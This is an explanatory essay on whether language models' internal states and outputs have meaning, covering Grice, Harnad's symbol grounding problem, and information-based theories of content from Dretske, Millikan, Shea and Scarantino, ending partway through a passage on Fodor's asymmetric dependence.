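# Information, meaning and representation in AI systems

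## What is being asked when we ask whether an AI system means anything?

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about Madrid has it, as do a map of Madrid and the name "Madrid", but the city itself does not. The term does not refer to doing something on purpose. Philosophers have long argued over how a physical thing comes to have this property, and they now also argue over whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, have it. A chatbot's sentences appear to be about the world. The program itself contains only numbers, though researchers often describe those numbers as "representing" the grammar of a sentence or the position on a game board. People who disagree about whether the sentences are literally about the world, or whether the numbers literally represent anything, are often asking different questions.

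Here are three cases. A walker sees smoke over a hill and concludes that there is a fire. A car's fuel gauge is stuck on "full", but the tank is nearly empty. A user asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain, and it prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain".

Smoke is about fire only in a weak sense. Fires make smoke, so anyone who knows this can infer a fire from smoke. But smoke cannot be wrong. If a walker sees smoke from a film crew's smoke machine and concludes that there is a fire, only the walker's conclusion is wrong.

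The gauge is wrong, and it gives the driver no information, since its jammed needle would point to "full" whatever was in the tank. When the driver fills up, the gauge becomes right but is still uninformative. So a thing can be right or wrong without carrying information, just as the smoke carries information without being able to be wrong.

Suppose a chatbot prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain." The sentence is about Madrid and Spain, and it is true. If the program had printed "Barcelona" instead of "Madrid", the sentence would have been false. It is harder to say whether the original sentence is about Madrid and Spain because of the English language, the person reading it, or something in the program.

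A representation is a state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Its content is what it represents, which for the gauge is that the tank is full. Its vehicle is the physical or computational state that has the content, which for the gauge is the position of the needle. A row of lit bars on a newer dashboard would be a different vehicle with the same content. A representation that is wrong about what it represents is a misrepresentation, and most philosophers hold that a state must be capable of misrepresenting to count as a representation. Millière and Buckner (2026), in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, hold that the capacity for error separates a representation from a mere causal effect.

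### Natural and non-natural meaning

We say both that smoke means fire and that a sentence means something, and these two uses of "mean" are one source of the confusion. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished them by applying five tests to two sentences, "Those spots mean measles" and "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full".

If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles, and it would be a contradiction to add that he hasn't. Three rings of the bell on a bus can mean that the bus is full even when it is half empty, because the conductor may have made a mistake. We can say that the conductor meant something by the rings, or at least should have, but nobody meant anything by the spots. We can also talk about "what was meant" by the rings, but not by the spots. The message of the bell can be put in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), whereas the spots do not mean "measles"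 in quotation marks. Finally, "The fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles" is a fair paraphrase of the original sentence about the spots. "The fact that the bell rang three times meant that the bus was full" is instead a new claim, about what the ringing is evidence of. That claim may well be true too, so one event can have both kinds of meaning at once.

Grice called the first kind natural meaning and the second non-natural meaning. Smoke has natural meaning, like the spots. In Grice's usage, smoke means fire only if there is a fire, though many later writers accept a looser connection. The gauge and the chatbot's sentence belong with the bell, at least by the test that matters most here, because each can be wrong.

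On Grice's account, the rings get their meaning from somebody's intention, in the everyday sense of a purpose. That person must intend to produce a belief in an audience, the audience has to recognise the intention, and that recognition has to help produce the belief. A man who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to draw a conclusion, but the handkerchief has no non-natural meaning because the detective can draw that conclusion without recognising the man's intention. Grice also compares a photograph with a drawing. A photograph of Mr X's wife with her admirer would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident, so whoever shows it to him need not mean anything by it in this sense. A drawing of the same scene would persuade him only if he took the artist to be telling him something.

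If non-natural meaning always depends on somebody's meaning something, then somebody must mean something by a chatbot's sentence for it to have such meaning, and it is hard to say who. Grice noticed a milder version of this problem with traffic lights. He was inclined to say that the change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but found it unnatural to say that anyone, such as the city corporation, meant this by it. Yet there still seemed to him to be "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". Those intentions are easy to find for traffic lights, because people agreed on what red was to mean and installed the lights accordingly. People also settled what the English words "Madrid" and "capital" mean, but nobody decided that the chatbot's sentence should appear on the screen.

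### Original and derived meaning

A thing has derived meaning when it means something only because of the minds or practices of others. The needle on a fuel gauge only moves, and the people who make and read the dial determine what its positions mean. If the factory had swapped the "full" and "empty" labels, the position that now means an empty tank would mean a full one. Original meaning does not depend on others in this way, and human thoughts are the usual example.

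The distinction once supplied a quick argument against thinking machines, which Nanay (2006) reports as one of the most influential. It holds that our intentionality is intrinsic, or original, while a computer's is parasitic on that of the programmer who designed the program. This suits a payroll program, where someone decided that a certain field would hold a salary, better than it suits a language model. No programmer assigned meanings to the numbers inside a language model; a training process produced them, and researchers have to find out afterwards what, if anything, they track. If those numbers have content, it does not come from a programmer in the way that the dial's content comes from its maker, though it might still come second-hand from the people who wrote the training text or who interpret the results.

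Some philosophers dispute the contrast by arguing that human meaning is also derived, from natural selection rather than from an engineer. If they are right, an AI system's meaning can't be dismissed just because it is derived, and the question becomes what kind of history is sufficient for meaning.

Derived meaning still matters. A fuel gauge has only derived meaning, but it can be wrong and leave a driver stranded, and a chatbot's false sentence about a drug dose is just as dangerous if its meaning is derived. But most people who ask whether AI systems mean anything want to know whether something in the system is about the world independently of the reader, not just whether a reader can understand the output. Seeing why that question is hard requires a rough idea of how these systems work.

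### How a language model is built

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set during training. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4's tokenizer, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens, so that the vector for "it" comes to reflect what "it" refers to in that sentence. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. At the end, it gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

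Pre-training adjusts the network's weights, often over trillions of words of text and code, so that the network gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting network continues text well but follows instructions badly. In post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. They also train the most advanced models to write out reasoning before answering, often using problems whose solutions a computer can check.

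### The symbol grounding problem

Text goes in and text comes out, and it is fair to wonder where the world is supposed to get in. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had raised the worry long before, about an older kind of AI program that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a second language from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every unknown word leads to a definition made up of other unknown words, and the search goes round and round without arriving at what anything means. This is the difficult version. It may not be hopeless, because scholars have deciphered ancient scripts under similar conditions, but they had a first language and a life in the world to work from. In the version that Harnad thinks impossible, the learner has to acquire Chinese as a *first* language from the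 same dictionary. A program that has only symbols, he argued, is in that position. People can interpret its symbols, but the interpretation is parasitic on meanings in their heads, as it is for the words in a book. (He presented John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about answering in Chinese by rule without understanding it, as another example of the same problem.)

Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A creature that can recognize horses from the shapes they cast on its retina can connect the word "horse" to them, and it can then learn other words through descriptions that use words like this one. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) says that analyses of dictionaries suggest about 1,000 directly connected words could be enough to define all the rest. He says that language models don't have even these connections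 and instead match patterns across an enormous body of text written by people who do have them, which he calls cheating.

Modern networks compute over vectors rather than looking up symbols in a rule book. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) restate the puzzle for these networks by asking whether the vectors of a network trained only on text are ever about dogs, uranium or rainstorms, or only about patterns in language. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, is central to Harnad's problem. They think language models can have this kind of grounding.

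Harnad had already replied to an early draft in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), where he objects that vector algebra still manipulates arbitrary shapes according to rules, so the change of format solves nothing. His 1990 paper was more favourable to neural networks. In it he denied that they were symbol systems and proposed using them to learn which features of sensory input identify a horse. The two positions are consistent if what matters is the network's input. On his view, a network that receives images of horses has a start that one receiving tokens lacks, however similar the two are internally.

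In the same exchange, an anonymous correspondent suggested that a model might be grounded through other people's experience, as a blind person learns about colour from the sighted. Harnad replied that blind people, and even Helen Keller, who was also deaf, can use such testimony because enough of their own words already connect to things they perceive and handle. That seems right about Keller, and it undermines the analogy, but it does not establish that perceiving and handling things is the only way for a state to be about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière reject that premise. They point out that people who live in the world wrote the training text, so the world shaped it, and that everyone depends on similarly long, indirect chains to refer to quarks and ancient cities. How much information such a chain can carry, and whether that is enough for meaning, are further questions. But a corpus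 differs from a dictionary in more than size, because much of it consists of people reporting what happened to them.

A robot might satisfy both sides. Harnad has always allowed that a robot could mean what it says, provided its abilities in the world matched a human being's over a lifetime. Developers now train single models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, on images, language and records of a robot's own movements. These models fall far short of Harnad's standard, but they make it harder to equate AI systems with systems trained only on text.

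### Four questions

Harnad objects that chatbots' words are grounded for us and not "for them". In the same 2023 exchange, he writes that he doesn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" means; he cares whether the words mean anything *to* the model. That question is different from the one about vectors and rainstorms, and people conflate at least four such questions.

Asking whether an AI system means anything can be asking at least four different things. The first is whether the model's internal states have content, for example whether a certain pattern of activations represents a plural subject and could do so incorrectly. The second is whether the sentences the model prints have meaning. The third is whether the system understands those sentences, and the fourth is whether it is conscious, that is, whether it has any experience at all. These questions can have different answers for the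 same object. A railway timetable has meaningful entries but no inner states to speak of. A jammed petrol gauge has a state with content, though only derived content, and nobody supposes that the gauge understands what it indicates.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss only the content of internal states and the meaning of the outputs those states help produce. They say that having such content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. One reader objected, in a comment on their post, that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This is true, but it doesn't contradict their claim, which is not about understanding. The same reader made a more serious objection, that no set of causal relations amounts to intentionality. This objection does bear on content and needs a separate answer.

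"Understanding" is the least settled of the terms, and people who use it often do not say what would count as understanding. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, is firm that ChatGPT does not understand and that nobody understands how it does what it can do. On his theory, understanding requires direct contact with things through the senses and through action, so he answers the questions about meaning and understanding together. Someone who defines understanding as using information flexibly across many tasks could agree with him on the facts about the model and still conclude that it understands.

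Public and expert opinion differ on whether language models are conscious. Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and describe an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some of the experts' reasons concern living bodies, and others concern missing architecture, such as the feedback loops that several theories of consciousness require. These reasons don't count against a pattern of activations having content unless content depends on experience. Some philosophers think it does, because they hold that nothing is about anything except by way of a conscious mind. They will answer all four questions together, and their answer for present language models will probably be no. But they need an argument that content depends on experience, because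 experience is not part of the definition of a representation as a state that stands for something and can be wrong about it.

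## What is it for one thing to carry information about another?

Smoke carries information about fire, and researchers often say that a language model's activations carry information about the grammar of a sentence. In both cases, somebody could learn about one thing by examining the other. Philosophers have tried to define this relation without mentioning a learner, because many hoped to use it to explain how minds come to know or represent anything.

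An obvious place to start is the mathematical theory of information that the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. In this theory, an event with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a one-in-eight event has 3. Shannon's main quantities are averages. The entropy of a source S is the average surprisal of its possible states s, and the mutual information between S and the received signals R is the average amount by which the signals reduce that uncertainty:

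H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R)

If a car's tank is full half the time and empty half the time, and the needle of its gauge always moves to match, the mutual information between needle and tank is 1 bit. If the gauge is wired backwards, so that the needle points to "full" exactly when the tank is empty, the mutual information is still 1 bit, because it measures how closely the needle and tank are correlated over many readings, regardless of which position goes with which state. It therefore doesn't determine what any single reading indicates. It is also symmetrical, so the tank carries 1 bit about the needle. Shannon acknowledged this limit and set aside the meaning of messages as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Isaac (2017) quotes this remark in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, but argues that the same mathematics can supply content.

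### Strict information

The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to know what a receiver can learn from one signal. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, restates the definition from Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. A signal r's being G carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r is G and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. If you know that John is at the gym, the office or the bar, you can infer from a message that he is at neither the gym nor the office that he must be at the bar. Without that knowledge, you could infer only that he is somewhere else in town.

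Dretske insisted on certainty partly because he held that information passes along chains: if A carries the information that B, and B carries the information that C, then A carries the information that C. He called this the Xerox principle, since a photocopy of a photocopy should still carry what was on the original page. The principle holds when the probabilities are 1, because every case of A is a case of B and every case of B is a case of C. It can fail with a threshold of 0.95. If each copying step is faithful with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, the chance that two steps are both faithful is about 0.90, which is below the threshold. After fourteen steps, the chance that all of them were faithful is less than one half. Dretske also wanted information to be able to yield knowledge, and a signal that leaves room for error seemed too weak for that.

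Almost nothing meets the standard. A ringing doorbell does not make it certain that there is a visitor, since a child may have pressed the button and run away. Dretske's partial defence was to treat some background conditions, such as intact wiring, as fixed features of the channel. But children who ring and run are too common to rule out this way, and alarm calls, frowns and footprints are unreliable in similar ways. Scarantino calls this the Stringency Problem. A second definition in the same book made the problem worse by requiring a law of nature or logic to connect signal and state. By 1988 Dretske accepted any condition that explained why the correlation persisted, but he still required the correlation to be perfect.

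### Soft information

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in *What Has Natural Information to Do with Intentional Representation?* (2000) that strict information leaves out most of what animals need to learn about their surroundings. She thought Dretske himself often seemed to use a softer notion than the one he had defined, and set out to define one. She called it "informationC" (C for correlation), and later "local information". A sign carries this softer information if it belongs to a type that correlates with what it signifies, and if there is a reason, "grounded in natural necessity", why the correlation continues through a period of time or from one part of a locale to another.

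One thing can carry information about another even if neither causes the other. Some bacteria in the northern hemisphere contain tiny magnets that steer them along the earth's magnetic field towards magnetic north. This takes them down into water with less oxygen, which suits them. Magnetic north does not cause the lack of oxygen, but the two are stably correlated in that hemisphere. In the southern hemisphere the same direction leads up towards the oxygen, so a northern bacterium moved there would swim the wrong way. A creature that relies on soft information has to stay within the domain where the correlation holds.

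A wood can also be a domain. Kiritani (2008), in *Proper Names and Local Information*, explains soft information using quail tracks, which pheasants might also leave. Suppose that quail made 95% of these tracks in one wood and pheasants made the other 5%, and that the figures were reversed in the next wood. A fox could use the tracks to find quail in the first wood, but would do better to expect pheasant from identical tracks in the second.

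Millikan set no numerical threshold for how strong the correlation must be. In her 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning*, she wrote that it is strong enough if it has actually influenced the use of the sign, through either natural selection or learning. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, points out that she uses the past tense. Read literally, this implies that a correlation no creature has ever exploited is not yet information, however strong it is. Soft information is then a relation between a sign, a thing and a user with a certain history, whereas Dretske pictured information as something already in the world for animals to pick up.

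Millikan added the condition that each individual sign must be connected with its object in the usual way. If quail usually make the tracks, a track made by a pheasant carries no soft information about quail. Stegmann objects that the pheasant's track belongs to the same imperfectly correlated type as the others, so if it carries no information, correlation alone cannot be enough for a sign to carry information. The objection seems fair, though Millikan could reply that she never claimed correlation was enough, since she also required a reason behind it.

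Her main target was a consequence that the philosopher Jerry Fodor had drawn from theories that base content on information. He wrote that a creature that necessarily can't distinguish Xs from Ys can't have a concept that applies to Xs but not to Ys. This is hard to avoid if the information has to be strict. Where there are pheasants, a track makes it certain only that a quail or a pheasant has passed. A fox that knew quail only by their tracks could then represent "quail or pheasant", but never quail. Millikan calls the consequence verificationist, meaning that it limits what a creature can think about to what it can check. She allowed that one basic kind of perception depends on strict information. But she held that soft information is enough for more sophisticated representations, and that a creature can represent Xs without being able to tell them from Ys. The fox in the first wood receives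 soft information about quail because quail leave most of the tracks there, and it doesn't need to be able to tell when a pheasant made a track.

This removes an obstacle to saying that the fox represents quail, but it doesn't show that the fox does. The tracks correlate even better with "quail or pheasant" than with quail, so if the fox represents quail in particular, something besides the correlation must explain why. Still, if Millikan is right, an AI model's inability to tell elms from beeches does not by itself show that none of its states represents elms.

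### Raising a probability

Stegmann distinguishes two meanings of "correlation". It can mean that two things often coincide, or that one makes the other more likely. If an electric shock follows 20% of tones but is just as likely without a tone, the two coincide fairly often, but the tone gives a rat no information about the shock.

In experiments by the psychologist Robert Rescorla, which Stegmann describes, rats learned to associate a tone with a shock as strongly as they could when the shock followed 40% of tones and never came without one. They learned nearly as well when it followed only 20% of tones and never came without one. But when the shock was 20% likely with or without the tone, they hardly learned the association at all. So a weak correlation can be useful, provided that the signal makes what it signals more probable. Millikan's early definition did not include this condition.

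Nicholas Shea's definition of 2007 did. According to Shea, R carries the correlational information that condition C obtains if and only if, for a common natural reason within some region and period,

chance(C | R occurs) > chance(C | R does not occur)

Shea kept Millikan's requirement that a correlation hold for a reason within a local domain, but on his definition a correlation counts even if it has never influenced anyone's use of a sign. R therefore carries information about every condition that it makes more likely for such a reason, and there may be a great many of these conditions.

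Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, dropped the common reason from the formula. On their account, a signal in state F carries natural information about an object's being in state G only if

P(G | F) > P(G | not F)

They state this only as a necessary condition, though Stegmann takes them to intend it as a sufficient one too. They also distinguish information *about* something being the case from information *that* it is the case. If a child rings the doorbell and runs away, the ring doesn't carry the information that a visitor is at the door, but it does carry information about whether there is one, namely that there probably is. In their informal remarks, they also require the correlation to be reliable, so that users can count on it in a range of future and counterfactual circumstances. Stegmann points out that the formula leaves this condition out.

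To compare these definitions in the two woods, we need to know how common quail are where there are no tracks. Suppose a walker inspects 1,000 patches of ground in each wood and finds tracks on 100 of them. Some quail cross hard ground without leaving tracks, and no quail crossed the patches with pheasant tracks.

| | First wood | Second wood | Both woods pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches inspected | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
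| Patches with tracks | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Tracks that quail made | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| All patches that a quail crossed | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| P(quail) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| P(quail, given tracks) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| P(quail, given no tracks) | 0.117 | 0.006 | 0.061 |
| log₂ of P(quail, given tracks) / P(quail) | 2.25 | 2.32 | 2.25 |

Tracks raise the probability of quail in both woods. By Shea's definition, a track in the second wood therefore carries the correlational information that a quail has crossed, although the odds are 19 to 1 that it was a pheasant. Scarantino objects to a similar case, in which a signal raises a probability from 0.01 to 0.02, and prefers to say that such a signal carries information *about* the condition. Shea could answer that the condition may itself be probabilistic, so that the track carries the information that a quail has crossed *with low probability*.

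### Making a difference

Scarantino's own account, published in 2015, has a place for what the receiver starts with. These background data, d, are propositions that somebody may or may not know. A signal r's being G carries incremental information about s's being F, relative to d, if and only if

P(s is F | r is G and d) ≠ P(s is F | d)

A signal can therefore inform by lowering a probability as well as by raising it. The amount of incremental information is

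log₂ [P(s is F | r is G and d) / P(s is F | d)]

which is positive when the signal raises the probability, negative when it lowers it and zero when it leaves it alone.

Background data help with another finding about rats that Stegmann reports. Rats first learn that a noise predicts a shock. The experimenter then presents a light together with the noise, again followed by the shock. Afterwards the light alone does not lead the rats to expect a shock, even though shocks were more likely when it was on. Relative to background data that include the noise, however, the light changed no probabilities, so on Scarantino's definition it carried no incremental information about the shock. (Probability does not explain everything that animals learn. Quail that fell ill after drinking blue water learned to avoid blue water, but quail that fell ill after drinking flavoured water did not learn to avoid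 the flavour.)

Scarantino also rejects the requirement that a correlation hold for a reason. Suppose you know that all the coins in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's pocket happen to be silver. If you then learn that a particular coin is in the pocket, you learn that it is silver. Scarantino counts this as natural information, although it is unreliable, because putting a copper coin in the pocket would not turn it to silver. In his view, Millikan and Shea confused the question of what information is with the question of when a signal transmits it reliably. He concedes that we may need the requirement again to explain how representation arises from information. This concession is important for AI. If every wolf in an image classifier's training photographs happens to stand on snow, snow carries information about wolves relative to those photographs, but the classifier may fail on wolves standing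 on grass.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms had proposed in 2010 that the content of a signal consists in how it moves probabilities. For a source with four possible states, A to D, the content is a list of four numbers:

⟨log₂ P(A | r)/P(A), log₂ P(B | r)/P(B), log₂ P(C | r)/P(C), log₂ P(D | r)/P(D)⟩

Scarantino discusses a signal that changes the probabilities of four equally likely states, A to D, to 0.07, 0.8, 0.07 and 0.06. Skyrms's list for this signal is roughly ⟨−1.84, 1.68, −1.84, −2.06⟩. Dretske would have said that the signal carries the information that the source is probably in state B.

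The list distinguishes the two fuel gauges. When the gauge is wired correctly, the reading "full" has the value +1 for a full tank and minus infinity for an empty one, and when it is wired backwards, these values are swapped. Shannon's mutual information averages all such values, weighted by how often each combination of signal and state occurs, and so loses the difference between the gauges. Isaac argues that the list is a genuine content because it gives each signal its own formal object, which we can evaluate against the world. His evidence includes work by Bullinaria and Levy, who built lists of this kind from how often words occur together and found that they did better on semantic tasks than other correlation-based models. On Isaac's reading, words carry natural meaning about other words, which differs from their conventional meaning about the world.

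Scarantino has two objections to Skyrms's proposal. The first is that the bare numbers don't identify the states whose probabilities have changed, which is easy to fix by labelling them. The second, more serious objection is that the numbers don't show how probable each state has become. By the log-ratio measure, a track carries slightly more information about quail in the second wood (2.32 bits) than in the first (2.25 bits), because it multiplies a tiny probability by 5 rather than a moderate one by 4.75. But a hungry fox needs to know that the resulting probability is 0.05 in the second wood and 0.95 in the first. Scarantino therefore defines the content of a signal as two lists, one of how far the signal moved the probability of each state and one of the resulting probabilities.

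### Do softer kinds of information pass along chains?

Once we give up certainty, we can no longer rely on the Xerox principle. Take ten equally likely cases, numbered 1 to 10. Let A be true in cases 1 and 2, B in cases 2, 3 and 4, and C in cases 3 and 4. The probability of B is 1/2 if A is true and 1/4 if A is false, so A raises the probability of B. The probability of C is 2/3 if B is true and zero if B is false, so B raises the probability of C. But A and C have no case in common, so if A is true, C is false.

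The chain breaks because A has a bearing on C that does not go through B: the one case in which A and B are both true is a case in which C is false. If A bears on C *only* by way of B, so that once we know whether B is true, A makes no further difference to C, then probability-raising does pass along:

P(C | A) − P(C | not A) = [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] × [P(C | B) − P(C | not B)]

If both differences on the right are positive, so is their product, but it is smaller than either of them unless one is 1. Two links with a difference of 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give about 0.35. A long chain can therefore carry soft information if each link depends only on the one before it, though the information weakens with every step. Millikan's condition on individual signs would also help with a chain from a quail to its track to a pattern on a fox's retina, since this pattern must come from this track,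 and this track from an actual quail. For the longer chain from the world through text to a language model, we would have to check each link and also check that the whole chain doesn't fail as in case 2.

### The reference-class problem

The probability that a quail made a particular track depends on which tracks we count. It is 0.95 if we count those in the first wood and 0.50 if we count those in both, and it could differ again if we counted only the tracks near the stream or only those from last winter. This is the reference-class problem. Millikan raised it against Shea in a 2007 reply, using a single magnetic bacterium as her example. Magnetic north correlates strongly with low-oxygen water in the northern hemisphere, but the correlation is different across the world's oceans as a whole. We could also draw a star-shaped region around the bacterium and count only inside it. Millikan argued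 that Shea's definition does not capture anything definite until someone specifies the relevant class. Her own earlier account was open to much the same question, and in the same reply she admitted that she had previously described her notion of locally recurrent information in a confusing way.

She also worried about events that happen only once. Suzy's mitten on the path to the side door is a sign that Suzy is home from school, and the fizzing of a home-made bomb is a sign that it is about to explode. But the mitten may never have lain there before, and nobody may have built another bomb like this one, so there may be no series of cases from which to calculate a frequency.

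Scarantino thinks that both problems come from treating probabilities as frequencies. If a probability is instead the degree of belief that the evidence makes rational, then the mitten raises the probability that Suzy is home, even if she rarely drops it. The quail track has a probability only relative to a given set of background data. This answer makes information relative to data that a receiver might have. Scarantino accepts this consequence and compares information to a car's speed, which is objective but relative to an observer.

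In *Natural information, intentional signs and animal communication* (2013), Millikan reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. She proposed that the right reference class consists of the samples that the animal or species using the sign has encountered. On this view, something is a natural sign only relative to an animal that can use it, as is true of food or shelter. She also replaced correlation with the non-accidental repetition of patterns. A correlation is a small pattern that recurs many times, but a very detailed pattern that recurs just once nearby is also unlikely to be an accident.

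Scarantino objects that a pattern can link two things even when one makes the other less likely. Suppose that fever lowers the probability of dengue from 0.1 to 0.0001, and raises the probability of flu from 0.1 to 0.1001 and of measles from 0.1 to 0.99. As he reads the 2013 account, if a patient with a fever has dengue, the fever is a natural sign of dengue, even though nobody could have learned from it that the patient had dengue. If the patient has flu, the fever is a sign of flu, although any sensible doctor would suspect measles.

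Millikan's 2017 book *Beyond Concepts* deals with part of this. According to Bar-On's reading notes, *Ruth Millikan/Beyond Concepts*, which Millikan lightly edited, the book says that one state of affairs carries correlational information about another only if it raises the other's probability. This requirement rules out the dengue case but not the flu case. Millikan now grades signs by strength, though, so she could call the fever a very weak sign of flu. She sets no minimum strength, because even a faint correlation is worth heeding when ignoring it could be disastrous.

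The book calls signs that carry natural information "infosigns" and says that they depend on what an animal can do. The animal must live where the correlation holds, recognise the sign and meet enough examples of it. It must also be able to read other signs that might mark where the correlation stops, as a fox might notice that it has left the first wood. The book counts Suzy's mitten as an indirect infosign, which somebody can read by combining several things they already know. The fizzing bomb, whose maker worked out beforehand what the fizzing would mean, is another. People can learn from one another's observations, so there is no fixed list of correlations that they might use as signs. Millikan (2025), in *Unicepts*, still refers readers to this book for what she means by "natural information".

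On this view, whether a pattern of activations carries information about the weather depends on who or what is using the pattern. A researcher may be able to read the weather off the pattern with a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose, even when the model's later layers can't use that information.

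## Why is carrying information not enough for meaning?

There are four arguments against the simplest version of the idea that a state represents whatever it carries information about. If this version were true, researchers could find out what a language model represents just by measuring correlations. Several philosophers have hoped to explain the content of brain states in roughly this way, because correlations hold whether or not anyone interprets them.

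### Information is everywhere

Vervet monkeys give a particular alarm call when an eagle approaches. The call makes it more likely that an eagle is nearby. As Stegmann points out, it also makes it more likely that something with feathers is approaching, that something with two eyes is approaching, and that other monkeys are running into the bushes. Yet researchers who study the monkeys take the call to be about an eagle or an aerial predator, not about eyes or bushes. The call raises the probability of all these things, so raising probability can't explain why researchers choose one over the others.

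The problem extends well beyond signals. Artiga and Sebastián observe in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that any state with causes and effects carries information about them. Rain and puddles, for example, carry information about each other. They conclude that a theory of representation must explain both why a state represents one thing rather than another and why it represents anything at all. Measures of correlation might help determine whether the call represents eagles or bushes, but they can't explain why the call represents something and the puddle doesn't, because both correlate with many things.

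Someone could accept that puddles represent rain. But then "this network represents the weather" would credit the network with nothing that a puddle lacks.

### Which link in the chain?

Suppose that seeing a dog causes a state, D, in an animal's brain. Light bounces off the dog and forms an image on the retina, cells in the retina fire, and other cells pass the activity on until D occurs. D carries information about the dog, but also about the light, the image and the firing cells. Carrying information is therefore not enough to make D about the dog rather than about one of these nearer causes. Philosophers call this the distality problem.

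If an animal's brain state carries information about a dog by way of a retinal image, it carries information about the image too. Similarly, if a pattern of activations in a language model carries information about yesterday's weather, it does so through the words in the prompt, and it also carries information about those words. The animal needs to avoid dogs, not retinal images, which is a reason to think its brain state represents dogs. But that reason depends on the animal's needs, which a correlation leaves out.

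### Dog or fox

Now suppose that foxes at dusk sometimes set off D as well. We would like to say that D means "dog" and that the animal has mistaken a fox for a dog. But D also carries information about foxes at dusk, so we could instead say that it means "dog or fox at dusk", in which case the animal has made no mistake. We could do the same for anything else that might set off D, including a stuffed dog or a dose of LSD. Fodor gave the best-known version of this difficulty in 1984 and called it the disjunction problem.

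The problem is worse under Dretske's strict definition of information, as it was with the quail tracks. D never makes it certain that there is a dog, so "dog" isn't even a candidate for what D means.

The problem can arise without error. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" may also set off D in a person's brain, but this person has no false belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out. We still need to know why D doesn't mean "dog or question about Fido".

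### Nothing makes a state wrong

Even if we could settle that D is about dogs, we would need a reason to call it *wrong* when a fox sets it off. Suppose moss grows on the north side of 90% of the trees in a forest. The moss on the other trees is an exception to the pattern, but it isn't mistaken, although a hiker who relies on it may be. Similarly, if dogs are present on 90% of the occasions when D occurs, this figure alone does not make the other 10% errors. Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, credits Dretske with the point that representations can be wrong but information in the technical sense cannot.

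A few philosophers would instead give up the idea that representations can be wrong. *Conceptual Flux* argues that no naturalistic theory of content allows for misrepresentation, and that we should judge concepts by their usefulness rather than their truth. On this view, when we say that somebody made an error, we are really saying that they replaced an old concept with a new one. This removes the problem but creates a serious difficulty, because a person who shouts "dog!" at a fox and then says "no, I was wrong" seems to be correcting a mistake, not replacing a concept.

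### Dretske's learning period

Dretske's own solution in 1981 was to look only at the period in which an animal learns. A teacher shows the animal real dogs in good light and makes sure that an internal state, D, comes to occur when, and only when, there is a dog. During this period D makes it certain that there is a dog, and this fixes D's content. If a fox later sets off D, D still means that there is a dog, so it is false.

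The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports two objections from Fodor. The first is that learning has no clear end, since children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time. This matters less for a neural network whose developers fix its weights on a particular day. The second objection is harder to avoid. If a fox had appeared at dusk just before the end of training, it would have set off D. So we could equally say that the animal learned to detect dogs or foxes at dusk, but met no foxes during training. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach it about dogs would explain the content of D by the content of the teacher's thoughts, which also needs explaining.

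The best reply is probably that the teacher would have corrected the animal, and that correction would have changed its brain until foxes stopped setting off D. We can describe this process without mentioning anybody's thoughts. But because it keeps some responses and removes others, it does more than create a correlation. It comes close to giving D a function, and Dretske himself introduced functions at this point.

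### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's alternative does not depend on history. He noticed that foxes set off D only because dogs do. If dogs no longer set it off, foxes wouldn't either, since the animal reacts to foxes only by taking them for dogs. But if the animal's eyesight improved and foxes no longer set off D, dogs still would. The dependence runs one way, so it is asymmetric. On Fodor's theory, D means "dog" if:

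1. it is a law that dogs cause D;
2. if anything else causes D, its power to do so depends on the power of dogs to do so, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition rules out cases like that of Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because food had already made them salivate, but whose salivation doesn't mean "food". None of the conditions depends on how often anything happens, so D could mean "dog" even if foxes cause it more often than dogs do.

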